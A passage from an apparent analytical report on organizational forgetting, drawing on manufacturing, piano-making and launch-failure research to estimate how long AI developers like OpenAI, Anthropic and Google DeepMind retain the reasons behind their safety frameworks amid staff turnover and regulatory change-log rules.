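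A company also loses reasons differently from skill when people leave. Two paramedics can attend twice as many patients as one, so an ambulance company loses some capacity with each resignation. But if four people know why a framework requires a particular test, three can leave and the fourth can still explain it. The developer may notice no loss until the fourth leaves too, and then it loses the whole explanation unless someone has written it down. Sharing a rationale among several people protects well against resignations that come one at a time, especially if those who remain explain it to each newcomer. It protects much less well when a whole team resigns or is disbanded.

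## Which kinds of knowledge last, and where they are kept

A repository is any place where an organization holds knowledge, such as its people, records, routines, tools or equipment. Writing a reason down moves it from people into records. A retention rate for a whole firm averages over all its repositories, so it cannot show whether the firm would keep more of what it learns by building it into a machine or by teaching it to staff. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these repositories by studying car-parts suppliers.

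### Technology, routines and people

*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) analysed 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 vendors of one car manufacturer. Each year the vendors lost more than 16 percent of the quality gains that came simply from making more parts, and about 13 percent of the gains that came from deliberate improvement initiatives.

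At those rates, half of a gain from practice disappears in about four years, and half of a gain from an initiative in about five. Benkard's estimate of the half-life at the L-1011 plant was only 17 months. The comparison is rough because Benkard's figure is for experience and the other two are for performance, which usually falls by less.

Gains from initiatives to improve the production process faded, but gains from quality assurance initiatives did not. Quality assurance generally involves checking the product, and a check built into the production line may keep catching defects after everyone has forgotten why it was added.

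Knowledge that vendors had built into technology also depreciated less than knowledge in their routines or their people. This makes sense for something like a fixture that holds a part in the only correct position, since it works as well for a novice as for the engineer who designed it, while a routine works only if people follow it.

The measured annual losses probably include knowledge that became obsolete as well as knowledge that was forgotten. RealKM's *How leaking knowledge can derail quality improvements* (2019) cites an engineer in the research who blamed falling quality on resignations, absent key staff, apprentices who ignore processes and changes of raw-material supplier. A vendor could remember how to press parts from one supplier's steel and still make worse parts from another's. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *‘Organizational forgetting’ erodes quality gains in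 supply chains*, Agrawal says that a vendor's earlier improvements no longer apply when it changes its products or methods. Agrawal's advice for both obsolete and forgotten knowledge is to revisit a fix from time to time, even if nothing seems wrong.

A follow-up study, *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Quality Knowledge Gained Through Spillover?* (Agrawal, Mukherjee and Muthulingam, 2020), examined 191 suppliers that sold similar products to a car manufacturer and a maker of commercial vehicles. At 93 of them, quality work for one customer also significantly benefited the other. These indirect gains faded by 19 percent a year, compared with 11 percent for gains from working with a supplier directly. The ranking of repositories differed from the earlier study's, with knowledge in routines eroding faster than knowledge in either technology or people.

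In both studies, knowledge lasted well in technology and badly in routines. Knowledge held by people lasted badly in the first study and better in the second. The studies share an industry and two authors, so their agreement about technology is weaker evidence than the same result from unrelated data would be. Because they disagree about people, it is unclear how long a drafter is likely to remember a safety rule, even if the drafter stays.

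A safety team uses all these repositories. For example, an automated test that runs before every release is technology, and the habit of sending some of its results to an outside expert is a routine. On this evidence the test should outlast the habit, but a team can have both without knowing why either exists.

### Rebuilding a discontinued piano

Tools can preserve a decision without their users needing to know about it. *The Making of a Steinway Grand* (Lenehan, 1982) describes a wooden ruler that workers at Steinway's New York factory used to set the height of piano keys. Its lower edge was slightly arched, so the middle keys of a concert grand sat a thirty-second of an inch higher than those at the ends. The extra height compensated for sagging, since pianists play the middle keys most. A worker who had never noticed the arch would still set the keys correctly. But if the factory had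 replaced the ruler with a straight one, the mistake might have taken years to show.

Much of what Steinway knew was in rulers, templates and people's heads. This became a problem when it revived the model K, an upright it had stopped making years before, because it had no drawings of the piano. Steinway gave the job to John Bogyos, an engineer who had worked there for 51 years and happened to have a K at home.

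Bogyos took the piano apart and drew the pieces. This gave him the size and position of everything he could see, but only as the original workers had built it, so he would probably have copied any mistake they had made. When some features looked questionable, he consulted records from Hamburg, where Steinway had also built the model. A second source can help separate a design from one workshop's errors.

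The hardest part was the soundboard, the thin wooden panel that amplifies the strings. On Bogyos's piano it seemed equally thick all over. He did not believe it, because piano makers had always thinned the board in certain areas to make it more flexible. He even drilled holes in it. An old foreman then let him copy pages from a black notebook, including pictures of where the board was thinned. Once Bogyos knew where to look, he found the thinning on his own piano too.

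The foreman's notebook recorded a detail that Bogyos could not get by examining the piano, but the detail could easily have been lost. Bogyos remembered when every foreman carried a book like this in a back pocket and passed on everything else by word of mouth. If the foreman had thrown the book away, Steinway might have built the new K with a stiffer soundboard and never known why it sounded different.

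None of this would have helped if Bogyos had accepted what the piano seemed to show. He kept looking because he knew what a soundboard has to do. That knowledge applied to every piano Steinway still made, so people at the factory had reason to remember it, while the exact pattern of thinning on a K had been useless since production stopped. Something similar may happen with safety rules. A team will probably forget why it chose fourteen days for a particular check before it forgets that automated graders make mistakes, because those mistakes affect much of its work.

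Steinway had lost a detail but still knew the reason for it. An AI developer with a published framework is more likely to have the detail and to have lost the reason, which is a harder problem to solve. Bogyos could test his idea against the wood, but a written requirement to wait fourteen days has no physical structure to examine, and several different reasons could have led to the same wording.

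Better drawings might not have been enough. Bogyos showed Lenehan his precise drawing of a metal bar that presses on the K's treble strings. An outside foundry had made several prototypes from it, and Steinway had rejected them all. One had a little extra metal at one corner. That would hardly matter on a truck, but on the piano a string had to pass under that corner, and the bar would have muffled a note. The drawing specified the gap but not its purpose, so the foundry had no way to know that this corner mattered more than another.

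Software teams can run into the same difficulty despite keeping much fuller records. Most use a version-control system, which stores every change to a program along with the date, the author and a short message. Suppose a developer makes a payment program wait two seconds before retrying, because one bank's server sometimes charges the customer twice if the second request comes sooner. The developer writes the message "add delay before retry". Three years later, after the developer has left, a colleague trying to speed up the program finds the delay. The system shows who added it and when, but the colleague cannot tell whether it is safe to remove, because the message lacks the one clause that would have explained it.

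### Lessons from failures

A safety team gets little practice with the rare dangers its framework covers, so its knowledge should fade sooner, but disasters are also memorable. The best evidence that lessons from failure last comes from rocket launches.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used an organization's past failures and successes to predict whether its next launch would fail, and estimated a separate depreciation rate for each kind of experience. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If both rates are constant, the half-life is about six years for lessons from failure and less than eight months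 for lessons from success.

Failures lead organizations to investigate, record the causes and decide who was responsible. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded and NASA did little about it. The next year foam came off in much the same way during the launch of Columbia, but this time the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died. Investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, producing a thorough record of a kind that the Atlantis launch did not.

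The 34 percent figure is less informative than it looks. Desai says in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that knowledge from success was often fleeting, but the same release reports that the researchers found little significant learning from success at all. As with the shipyards, a retention rate means little if the experience had hardly any effect. The 89 percent figure is more useful because past failures did make later ones less likely.

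Even if an organization retains 89 percent of its knowledge each year, only about a quarter remains after twelve years. After faulty booster wiring destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, the American launch industry inspected the wiring on existing boosters, tested how insulation wears, and developed procedures and special tools to prevent damage, according to The Space Review. Despite this thorough response, the same kind of failure happened again twelve years later. One repeat does not establish a rate, and The Space Review attributes it more to the difficulty of applying a lesson to other cases than to the passage of time.

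Research on drug companies is less encouraging than the launch figures. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed a theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents, which were seventeen years apart. They argue that after a serious error, an organization focuses more on safety and less on other aims, such as innovation, but that this effect weakens and the other aims regain priority, which leads to the next error.

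The researchers tested the theory on companies that introduced new drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error, such as one that led them to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials. These changes faded with time.

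According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, Polidoro's explanation is that outside pressure eases once the public and the press move on, while a run without accidents makes people inside the company feel safe. The researchers also list turnover, reorganizations, investors' demands and new executives as possible causes, so the result does not show that companies forget because people leave.

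The study by Haunschild and colleagues may not show that companies forget. It measured what companies did, and found that they gave safety less priority over time. A company can do less to prevent another error while still remembering the last one in detail. Some of the decline could also be sensible, because a company that has just withdrawn a drug has urgent questions to answer and needs fewer trials once it has answered them.

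That distinction helps reconcile the two studies. After a launch failure, engineers can redesign the faulty part, and the new design keeps preventing the failure whether or not anyone still worries about it. The car-parts studies also found that knowledge built into technology lasts relatively well. Extra caution, however, lasts only if people keep renewing it when they could be doing something else. So a fix may last for years after the concern behind it has gone, and the people who inherit the fix may not know how much depends on it.

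Neither study offers much evidence about dangers that have not yet caused harm, which many provisions in AI safety frameworks address. Nobody has had to investigate a catastrophe caused by an AI-designed pathogen, for example, so drafters who set a threshold for that risk rely on threat models, test results and perhaps a few near misses. Madsen and Desai found that organizations learn poorly from near misses and small failures. An 89 percent retention rate is therefore too optimistic for most of these provisions, though it would be more plausible for a rule that a developer wrote after a public failure.

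Research on this kind of forgetting is still at an early stage. Broekema (2025) wrote the conceptual article *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* to encourage more research.

### AI tools as a place to keep knowledge

Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that machine learning can erode a company's expertise, even if technology keeps knowledge better than routines do. They contrast it with older software that follows explicit rules, such as rejecting any casting more than 40 millimetres wide, which stay the same until someone changes them. A machine-learning system instead relies on patterns in past data, and its predictions get worse as the world departs from those data (model drift). People then have to repair the system.

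The University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* (2026) describes how this could become a cycle. A company gives a task such as quality control to an AI system. Employees who used to do the task leave or forget how to do it for lack of practice, and new recruits never learn it properly. When the system becomes outdated and needs repair, fewer people can judge which of its predictions are wrong and which variables still matter. Those who remain may also have picked up the system's mistakes by trusting it. Each round of use and repair could leave the company with less expertise for the next.

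This theory is built from earlier research and has no new data, so it proposes a mechanism but does not estimate how fast it happens. Hannover Messe's *Leveraging AI, Preserving Human Expertise* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that support parts of it. In one, Microsoft researchers asked more than 300 knowledge workers about some 900 uses of generative AI, and those who trusted it more tended to report thinking less critically. In the other, Bastani and colleagues found that learners who used an AI system without safeguards did better while they had it, but after it was taken away they did worse than people who had never had it. Both studies are about individuals over fairly short periods. They make the first half of the cycle more believable, but they do not show a company losing the ability to repair its own systems.

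The argument applies fairly directly to safety testing. Suppose the developer that ended its fourteen-day wait stops using outside biologists altogether, because its automated grader now grades as well as they do. Two years later, new models give dangerous advice in forms that nobody tested the grader on. The developer needs biologists who can recognize the grader's mistakes, but it may have none who have graded a model's answers recently. It could avoid this by having specialists grade a small sample at every release, though this would take back some of the time the grader saved.

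Other AI tools store and search text, and there is a stronger case for using them to preserve reasons. The business magazine Acumen describes tools that summarize meetings as they happen and turn emails, presentations and notes into organized records. Such tools could prevent much of the loss that de Holan and Phillips call failure to capture. If two drafters settle on a fourteen-day wait in a recorded meeting, their reasons survive even if neither writes a memo.

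AI also makes old records easier to find. Fortune (2026) describes company archives as more often scattered than missing, and predicts that they will supply AI tools with a firm's real history. An assistant that had read the documents in Pilkington's boxes could find one without knowing who deposited it. It could also bring up old decisions unprompted, for instance by showing the drafters' discussion of a rule to anyone who starts to edit it. Such reminders might have helped the energy company managers who had never heard of their firm's earlier investment in solar power.

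These tools have weaknesses. People may be less frank in a meeting that software is recording, especially about an embarrassing failure, and may settle the difficult points in private afterwards. Companies can also be selective about what they preserve. Fortune's example is the consulting firm Booz Allen, which marked its 110th year with executive interviews and a digital archive of pivotal moments, including its work for NASA during the space race. Such an archive is unlikely to explain why a tedious internal check exists.

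A language model may also invent a plausible reason for a rule when the records contain none. This would be worse than finding nothing, because a team that could have been careful had it known the reason was missing may instead delete the rule once the invented reason no longer applies. An assistant is much safer for this purpose if it links every answer to the original document and gives the document's date, and if the people asking open the document.

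Gerlach and Lange are mostly concerned with judgement, which weakens when people stop using it. Stored text does not weaken with disuse, though its assumptions can become outdated. A developer that relies heavily on AI could therefore have excellent records of why it adopted its rules but too few people able to tell whether those reasons still hold.

### How a rationale differs from a production skill

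Most of the measured rates are for knowledge that people use all the time. A riveter practises every day, but a safety team may discuss the reason for a threshold only when it revises the framework. The knowledge-stock equation can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that understanding of a reason fades by 4 percent a month, the rate Benkard estimated for experience, and that each discussion adds one unit. A team that discussed the reason every month would build up a stock of 25 units. If it did so once a year, the stock would peak at about 2.6 units and fall to about 1.6 before the next discussion.

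The equation probably exaggerates the difference, because someone can understand a reason the first time they hear it, and the twenty-fifth hearing adds very little. A yearly discussion could be enough if it includes someone who knows the reason and someone who has not heard it before.

A reason is also much easier to write down than a skill. During the Second World War, Steinway made glider parts for the Army, which insisted on a drawing of everything, even the screws. The chief engineer decided that pianos should be documented the same way, and Bogyos wrote out every operation in a set of binders. Decades later, colleagues had spent three years putting the information on a computer and had not finished. Yet the missing explanation for the foundry's metal bar, that a string passes under one corner, would have fitted on one line of the drawing. Written records may also be why the engineering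 firm showed virtually no depreciation. AI developers can write down their reasons too, but this is easy only while somebody still knows them. How much they have published varies.

Forgetting a reason also doesn't make any routine measurement worse. By contrast, the car manufacturer could track its vendors' quality, launch operators knew when a rocket had failed, and a pianist would have heard the muffled note. Researchers need records like these to estimate a retention rate, and managers need them to notice a problem. A safety team that has forgotten the reason for a threshold may even test models faster because it no longer argues about borderline results, and anyone judging it by output would think it had improved.

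## Who has left AI developers, and which reasons are on record

Outsiders can find out roughly how many people leave an AI developer, who ran its safety teams and when, and which reasons it has published for its safety policies. They can't count how many of its staff still know why a rule is in its safety framework. As of late 2026, much more is public about OpenAI's staff than about Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's.

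### How many people stay, and how many join

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers with its own software. For each company, it calculated what share of the people who had joined at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year.

| Company | Still employed after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
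| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

OpenAI therefore lost a third of its recruits within two years, and Anthropic lost a fifth. The figures cover employees in general, with no separate count for safety staff, and Meta's covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. SignalFire took its dates from LinkedIn profiles, which people may not update when they leave, so the true retention rates could be somewhat lower. The firm also helps the companies it invests in to recruit, and its report advertises its software. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably real, but the two-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could easily be due to chance.

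Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the 80 percent as a retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had started a month before. But SignalFire measured the share of employees who were still at the company two years after they were hired. It gives no figure beyond two years, and somebody who helps to draft a safety framework may well have been there longer.

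Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported how many people joined each company for every one who left, and how fast this workforce has grown at three of them.

| Company | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in technical staff |
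|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The later fall could be due to more departures, fewer hires or both. Similarly, a company that more than doubles its staff every year will have a high ratio even if it loses people at an ordinary rate, so Anthropic's ratio of 22 does not mean that few people leave.

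Fast hiring also dilutes a company's knowledge, as López and Suñé found on the cod line. OpenAI's technical staff has nearly doubled each year, so a year after the company adopts a policy, only about half of the technical staff were there when it was adopted, even if nobody has left. At Anthropic the share would be about two-fifths. These shares may exaggerate the problem, since a safety team can grow more slowly than the company, and most engineers have no say over the safety framework. Zeki also leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, who probably include many of the people who write and approve safety frameworks.

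The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, named 29 authors, and by Zeki's count 13 of them have since left the company. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work during the previous year. Nobody can count departures this way for most safety frameworks, because companies seldom publish a full list of who drafted them.

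### OpenAI's safety staff

Most press coverage of safety departures is about OpenAI. Its Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that April. He said that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, and that only about 16 were left by August. That would be a loss of nearly half in well under a year, far faster than the rate implied by the company-wide figures. However, this is one critic's estimate, and it covers researchers working on how to control future systems, who did not necessarily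 write the framework. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety.

Other senior people followed. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and the company split his team among other departments. Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left in November. OpenAI had formed a safety committee in May 2024 whose original members included five senior technical staff. By April 2025, only two of the five were still in the same or similar jobs, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics.

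The team closest to the framework is Preparedness, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. The table combines the accounts in Obsolete and in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

| From | Who led the work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Aleksander Mądry | Moved to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Moved to healthcare applications |
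| Spring 2025 | Several teams, with Sandhini Agarwal in charge of governance | OpenAI hired a single head again |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic | Moved to the implications of self-improving AI |
| Summer 2026 | Separate leads for each kind of risk, under Saachi Jain | Current arrangement as of August |

Mądry, Candela and Scandinaro all moved to other work inside OpenAI, so these handovers would not appear in a list of people who had left the company. Their successors could still ask them about old decisions, but a former head who now works on healthcare has little reason to think about why a threshold was set at a particular level.

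Candela started his new job about three weeks before OpenAI's April 2025 publication of the second version of its framework, the one with the 2021 baseline. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been "really closely involved" in preparing that version, so at least one of the people who knew it best was working on something else when it came out.

OpenAI gave the governance work to a Safety Advisory Group whose leader serves for one year. A spokesperson said this would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh views. Changing the leader every year could spread the reasoning to more people if each leader explains it to the next, but some of it could be lost each time an outgoing leader is too busy to do so. OpenAI has not published how its handovers work.

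The next large change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI. He had joined in 2021 and succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, and his work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that he left as the company put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, with Jain as interim head of safety systems. Glaese already led alignment research, and Jain had led safety teams. A company loses less in a handover like this than when it hires a replacement from outside, as OpenAI did with Scandinaro.

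Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told WIRED that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He also said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate. Gizmodo joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that the company was cutting back its procedures to release products faster. That same week, Josh Achiam resigned as chief futurist. He had led another safety group, Mission Alignment, until OpenAI disbanded it in February.

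A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness too. OpenAI denied this on August 18, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report, but the two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mainly over whether to call it a team. One argument for the arrangement, given in The Next Web, is that people who assess a risk work better when they sit beside the engineers who build the system. The arrangement could help or hinder OpenAI in remembering the reasoning behind its framework. A specialist in biology is more likely to remember the reasons for the biological threshold, but there may be nobody whose job is to remember the reasons for rules that apply to every kind of risk, such as when to halt a deployment.

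### The resignation of a drafter

On October 3, 2026, David Robinson announced in an essay in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, names him as the main drafter of the framework's second version, which was still in force.

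This is the clearest public case of an AI developer losing someone who knew the reasons for its current rules. How much OpenAI lost depends on facts that are not public, such as whether Robinson left notes and how many colleagues had heard the same arguments. OpenAI had not named a successor that day, but that means little so soon after a resignation.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as complaining that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next and so "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Robinson wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors its models. Robinson is not reported to have said that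 OpenAI had forgotten anything. A company in a hurry may also tolerate forgetting, as the Air Force organizations in Lee's study did, but this is an inference from Robinson's complaint.

Robinson's essay mentions that after three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which takes the wording from TechCrunch. Robinson must have joined in the spring of 2023, some months before OpenAI published the first version of its framework. If so few employees have been there longer, most of the people now at OpenAI probably arrived after the first version and never heard the discussions that led to it.

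The launch reports, known as system cards, will remain after their author leaves OpenAI. Each one describes how the company trained and tested a model, what the model could do in dangerous areas, which safeguards the company added and what risk remained. A successor can read them to see how OpenAI has applied its thresholds. They are less helpful for judging whether a threshold was in the right place, because they are about the model.

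The day before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers. According to a company statement in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), they had handled sensitive information improperly. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. Public accounts do not indicate whether any of the three had worked on the framework, so the dismissals add to the number of safety staff who have left but provide no information about the framework's reasoning.

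### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's departures have attracted less attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned on February 9, 2026, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving. Scandinaro went to OpenAI the same month.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Coxon was not a safety specialist, but had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's safety leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with some of Coxon's claims. Both were still at the company, so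 sharing a leaver's worries does not always lead people to resign.

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person formally responsible for its framework, at least once. Jared Kaplan took over the job from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders who were at Anthropic when it adopted the first version of the framework, so Kaplan did not have to rely on written records to learn its history.

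Reports on Google DeepMind's turbulent year are mostly about scientists and executives. In August 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left to start a company. Neither event shows what happened to the people who drafted DeepMind's safety framework. DeepMind did not respond when Fortune asked about Zeki's figures.

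The three are hard to compare because they get different amounts of coverage. OpenAI's critics write essays and talk to reporters, and journalists now look for the next resignation. A policy researcher who moves quietly from Google DeepMind to a university would not make the news. Even OpenAI did not publicly announce Mądry's and Candela's job changes, and Candela's became known only because he mentioned it on LinkedIn. The lack of a similar list for Google DeepMind is therefore only weak evidence that its safety staff has changed less.

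People who change employers take their knowledge of the reasons for safety policies with them. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Schulman moved to a third company within about six months. The person best able to explain and defend one developer's safety rule may now work at another. That could help the industry as a whole, but OpenAI cannot easily ask a competitor's employee why OpenAI once ruled out a different threshold.

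### The reasons companies publish

When developers revise their frameworks, they more often explain why they changed a rule than why they had it in the first place. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, called for new tests at least every three months because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. Its change log gives a sensible reason: the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been making the tests more thorough.

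Someone who joins Anthropic now can learn from this explanation why a three-month testing interval was too short, but not why the drafters picked three months over two or six, or how much a model would have to improve between tests before they would have worried. A manager who wanted to extend the interval to a year would need to know that, but would find only a good argument for the earlier extension.

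Anthropic gave a much fuller explanation in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and withdrew its promise to hold back more powerful models, whatever its competitors were doing, until it had the required safeguards. In the accompanying post, the company described what it had hoped for when it adopted the policy in 2023, such as forcing itself to build safeguards in time and encouraging other developers to adopt similar rules. It then said which of these hopes had come true, and argued that one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

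A statement of original purpose like this is rare, and it will help whoever has to decide whether to restore the promise. But it covers the policy as a whole and doesn't explain most of the individual thresholds. The people who wrote it were also defending a decision to abandon part of the policy. People in that position may honestly remember the original reasons as weaker than they were, so a memo from 2023 would be better evidence. Anthropic's archive of safety goals records reasons from the time, but only for goals set since the rewrite.

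The second version of OpenAI's framework explains how the company decides which dangers to track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either too sudden or too permanent to put right afterwards. A later reader can use these criteria to work out why a danger is on the list and to notice when it no longer belongs there. OpenAI also published a list of changes. For instance, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with that risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them.

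OpenAI's list of changes left out a deletion. The first version had promised safety tests on models that OpenAI had trained further to perform well in dangerous areas such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the promise was gone and that the list didn't mention it. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Obsolete reported. Such tests are presumably meant to show how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it for harm, but a reader of the second version has no reason to think about that question. Readers might still ask about a rule that was altered, since some text remains, but nothing in the new version prompts them to ask about one that was deleted. A change log is therefore most valuable for recording deletions, and leaving them out does the most damage.

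Google DeepMind puts more of its reasoning in the framework itself. For each dangerous capability, it recommends a level of security and gives a sentence or two of justification, typically about how much harm could follow if the model's weights leaked. One of the main additions in version 3.0, published in September 2025, was a threshold for models that can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. The company's blog post about the release connected this threshold to its own research on how manipulation by AI works. A successor would learn from this why Google DeepMind added the threshold in that year and not earlier, but would learn less about why it set the threshold where it did.

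All three companies are far better at publishing the danger behind a provision than the assumptions behind it or the options they rejected. Each framework identifies biological weapons as a concern. Some assumptions are published, as in Anthropic's archive, but rejected options hardly ever are, although they are the hardest part to reconstruct later. Companies have legitimate reasons to leave them out. A detailed account of which attacks the drafters considered could help an attacker, and staff may argue less freely if they expect the public to read what they said. A company can avoid both problems by keeping the full account in its own files.

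### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The short deadline should help, since the company has to write the reason down while the people who made the decision probably still work there and remember it.

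The law requires companies to justify changes to their rules, but it requires no comparable justification for the rules they started with. OpenAI adopted the 2021 baseline in April 2025, before the law took effect, so California will never require it to explain why it chose 2021 as long as it leaves that wording alone. If OpenAI changes the year, it will have to justify the new one, but it could do so without mentioning what was wrong with the old one. A rule that stays unchanged for years could therefore have less explanation on the public record than one that is revised often.

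The law does not set a length for the justification, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. Anthropic's published compliance framework for the California law is separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so the duty to justify changes may not cover every edit to that policy. Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must then keep the full text for five years.

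The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Under its safety chapter, each update to a company's safety framework should come with a change log that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. Unlike the California law, the code has no exception for immaterial changes, so an omission like the one Adler noticed would be harder to defend.

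The code also requires signatories to justify original provisions. They must describe and justify the criteria they use to decide that a risk is acceptable, including their risk tiers, so the framework must explain why a threshold exists even if the threshold never changes. The framework goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, while the public may see only a summary. The AI Office may therefore hold some of the best explanations. They would survive the departure of every drafter, and a company that lost its own copy could in principle request one, but outside researchers cannot use them to check how much the company remembers.

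Neither set of rules requires a developer to establish who on its staff can explain a provision, or whether anyone has read the justification since its author wrote it. A developer could meet every requirement with a well-kept archive that nobody opens, like the boxes at Pilkington.

### What the companies keep to themselves

Published reasons are only a small part of what a developer writes down. Drafting a framework also produces earlier versions with margin comments, emails between the safety team and the lawyers, and slides for the executives who approve it. Companies now store most of this automatically, and an AI tool could search it. A company with a thin public change log may therefore have an excellent internal record, or it may have thousands of messages in which nobody states the reason for a rule because everyone in the conversation already knew it.

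An anonymous former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If this was typical in 2025, some staff had trouble finding out what the commitments were, let alone the reasons for them. But this is one person's experience, and the employee may have worked far from the teams that tracked the commitments. The employee also describes never receiving the knowledge, which is a different problem from the company losing it.

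The same caution applies to the departures. The news reports of Robinson's resignation don't show whether OpenAI had a full set of notes, several colleagues who could explain every threshold, or neither.

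## What the research predicts for AI safety frameworks

This section uses published figures on forgetting and staff retention, along with a few assumptions, to estimate roughly how long an AI developer will remember the reasons for its safety rules. The estimates are illustrations and use invented numbers where no published figure exists. They are mainly useful for showing which facts about a company matter most.

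### Applying the production rates directly

The simplest estimate treats the reasoning behind a framework as a stock of knowledge and applies a factory's retention rate to it. If nothing replenishes the stock for two years, 0.1 percent of it remains at the monthly retention rate (λ) of 0.75 from the 1990 shipyard study (0.75^24), and 38 percent remains at Benkard's λ of 0.96 for the L-1011. Thompson found that the shipyards may have forgotten nothing, which would correspond to a λ of 1 and no loss.

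On these figures, a company could remember anywhere from almost none to all of its reasoning after two years. Averaging the three results gives 46 percent retention, but that number depends entirely on which studies are included. Dropping the extremes leaves César Hidalgo's figure for the shipyards, a loss of 3 to 6 percent a month, which implies that a company would retain between 23 and 48 percent after two years. However, that rate describes shipbuilding and may not apply to the reasoning behind safety policies.

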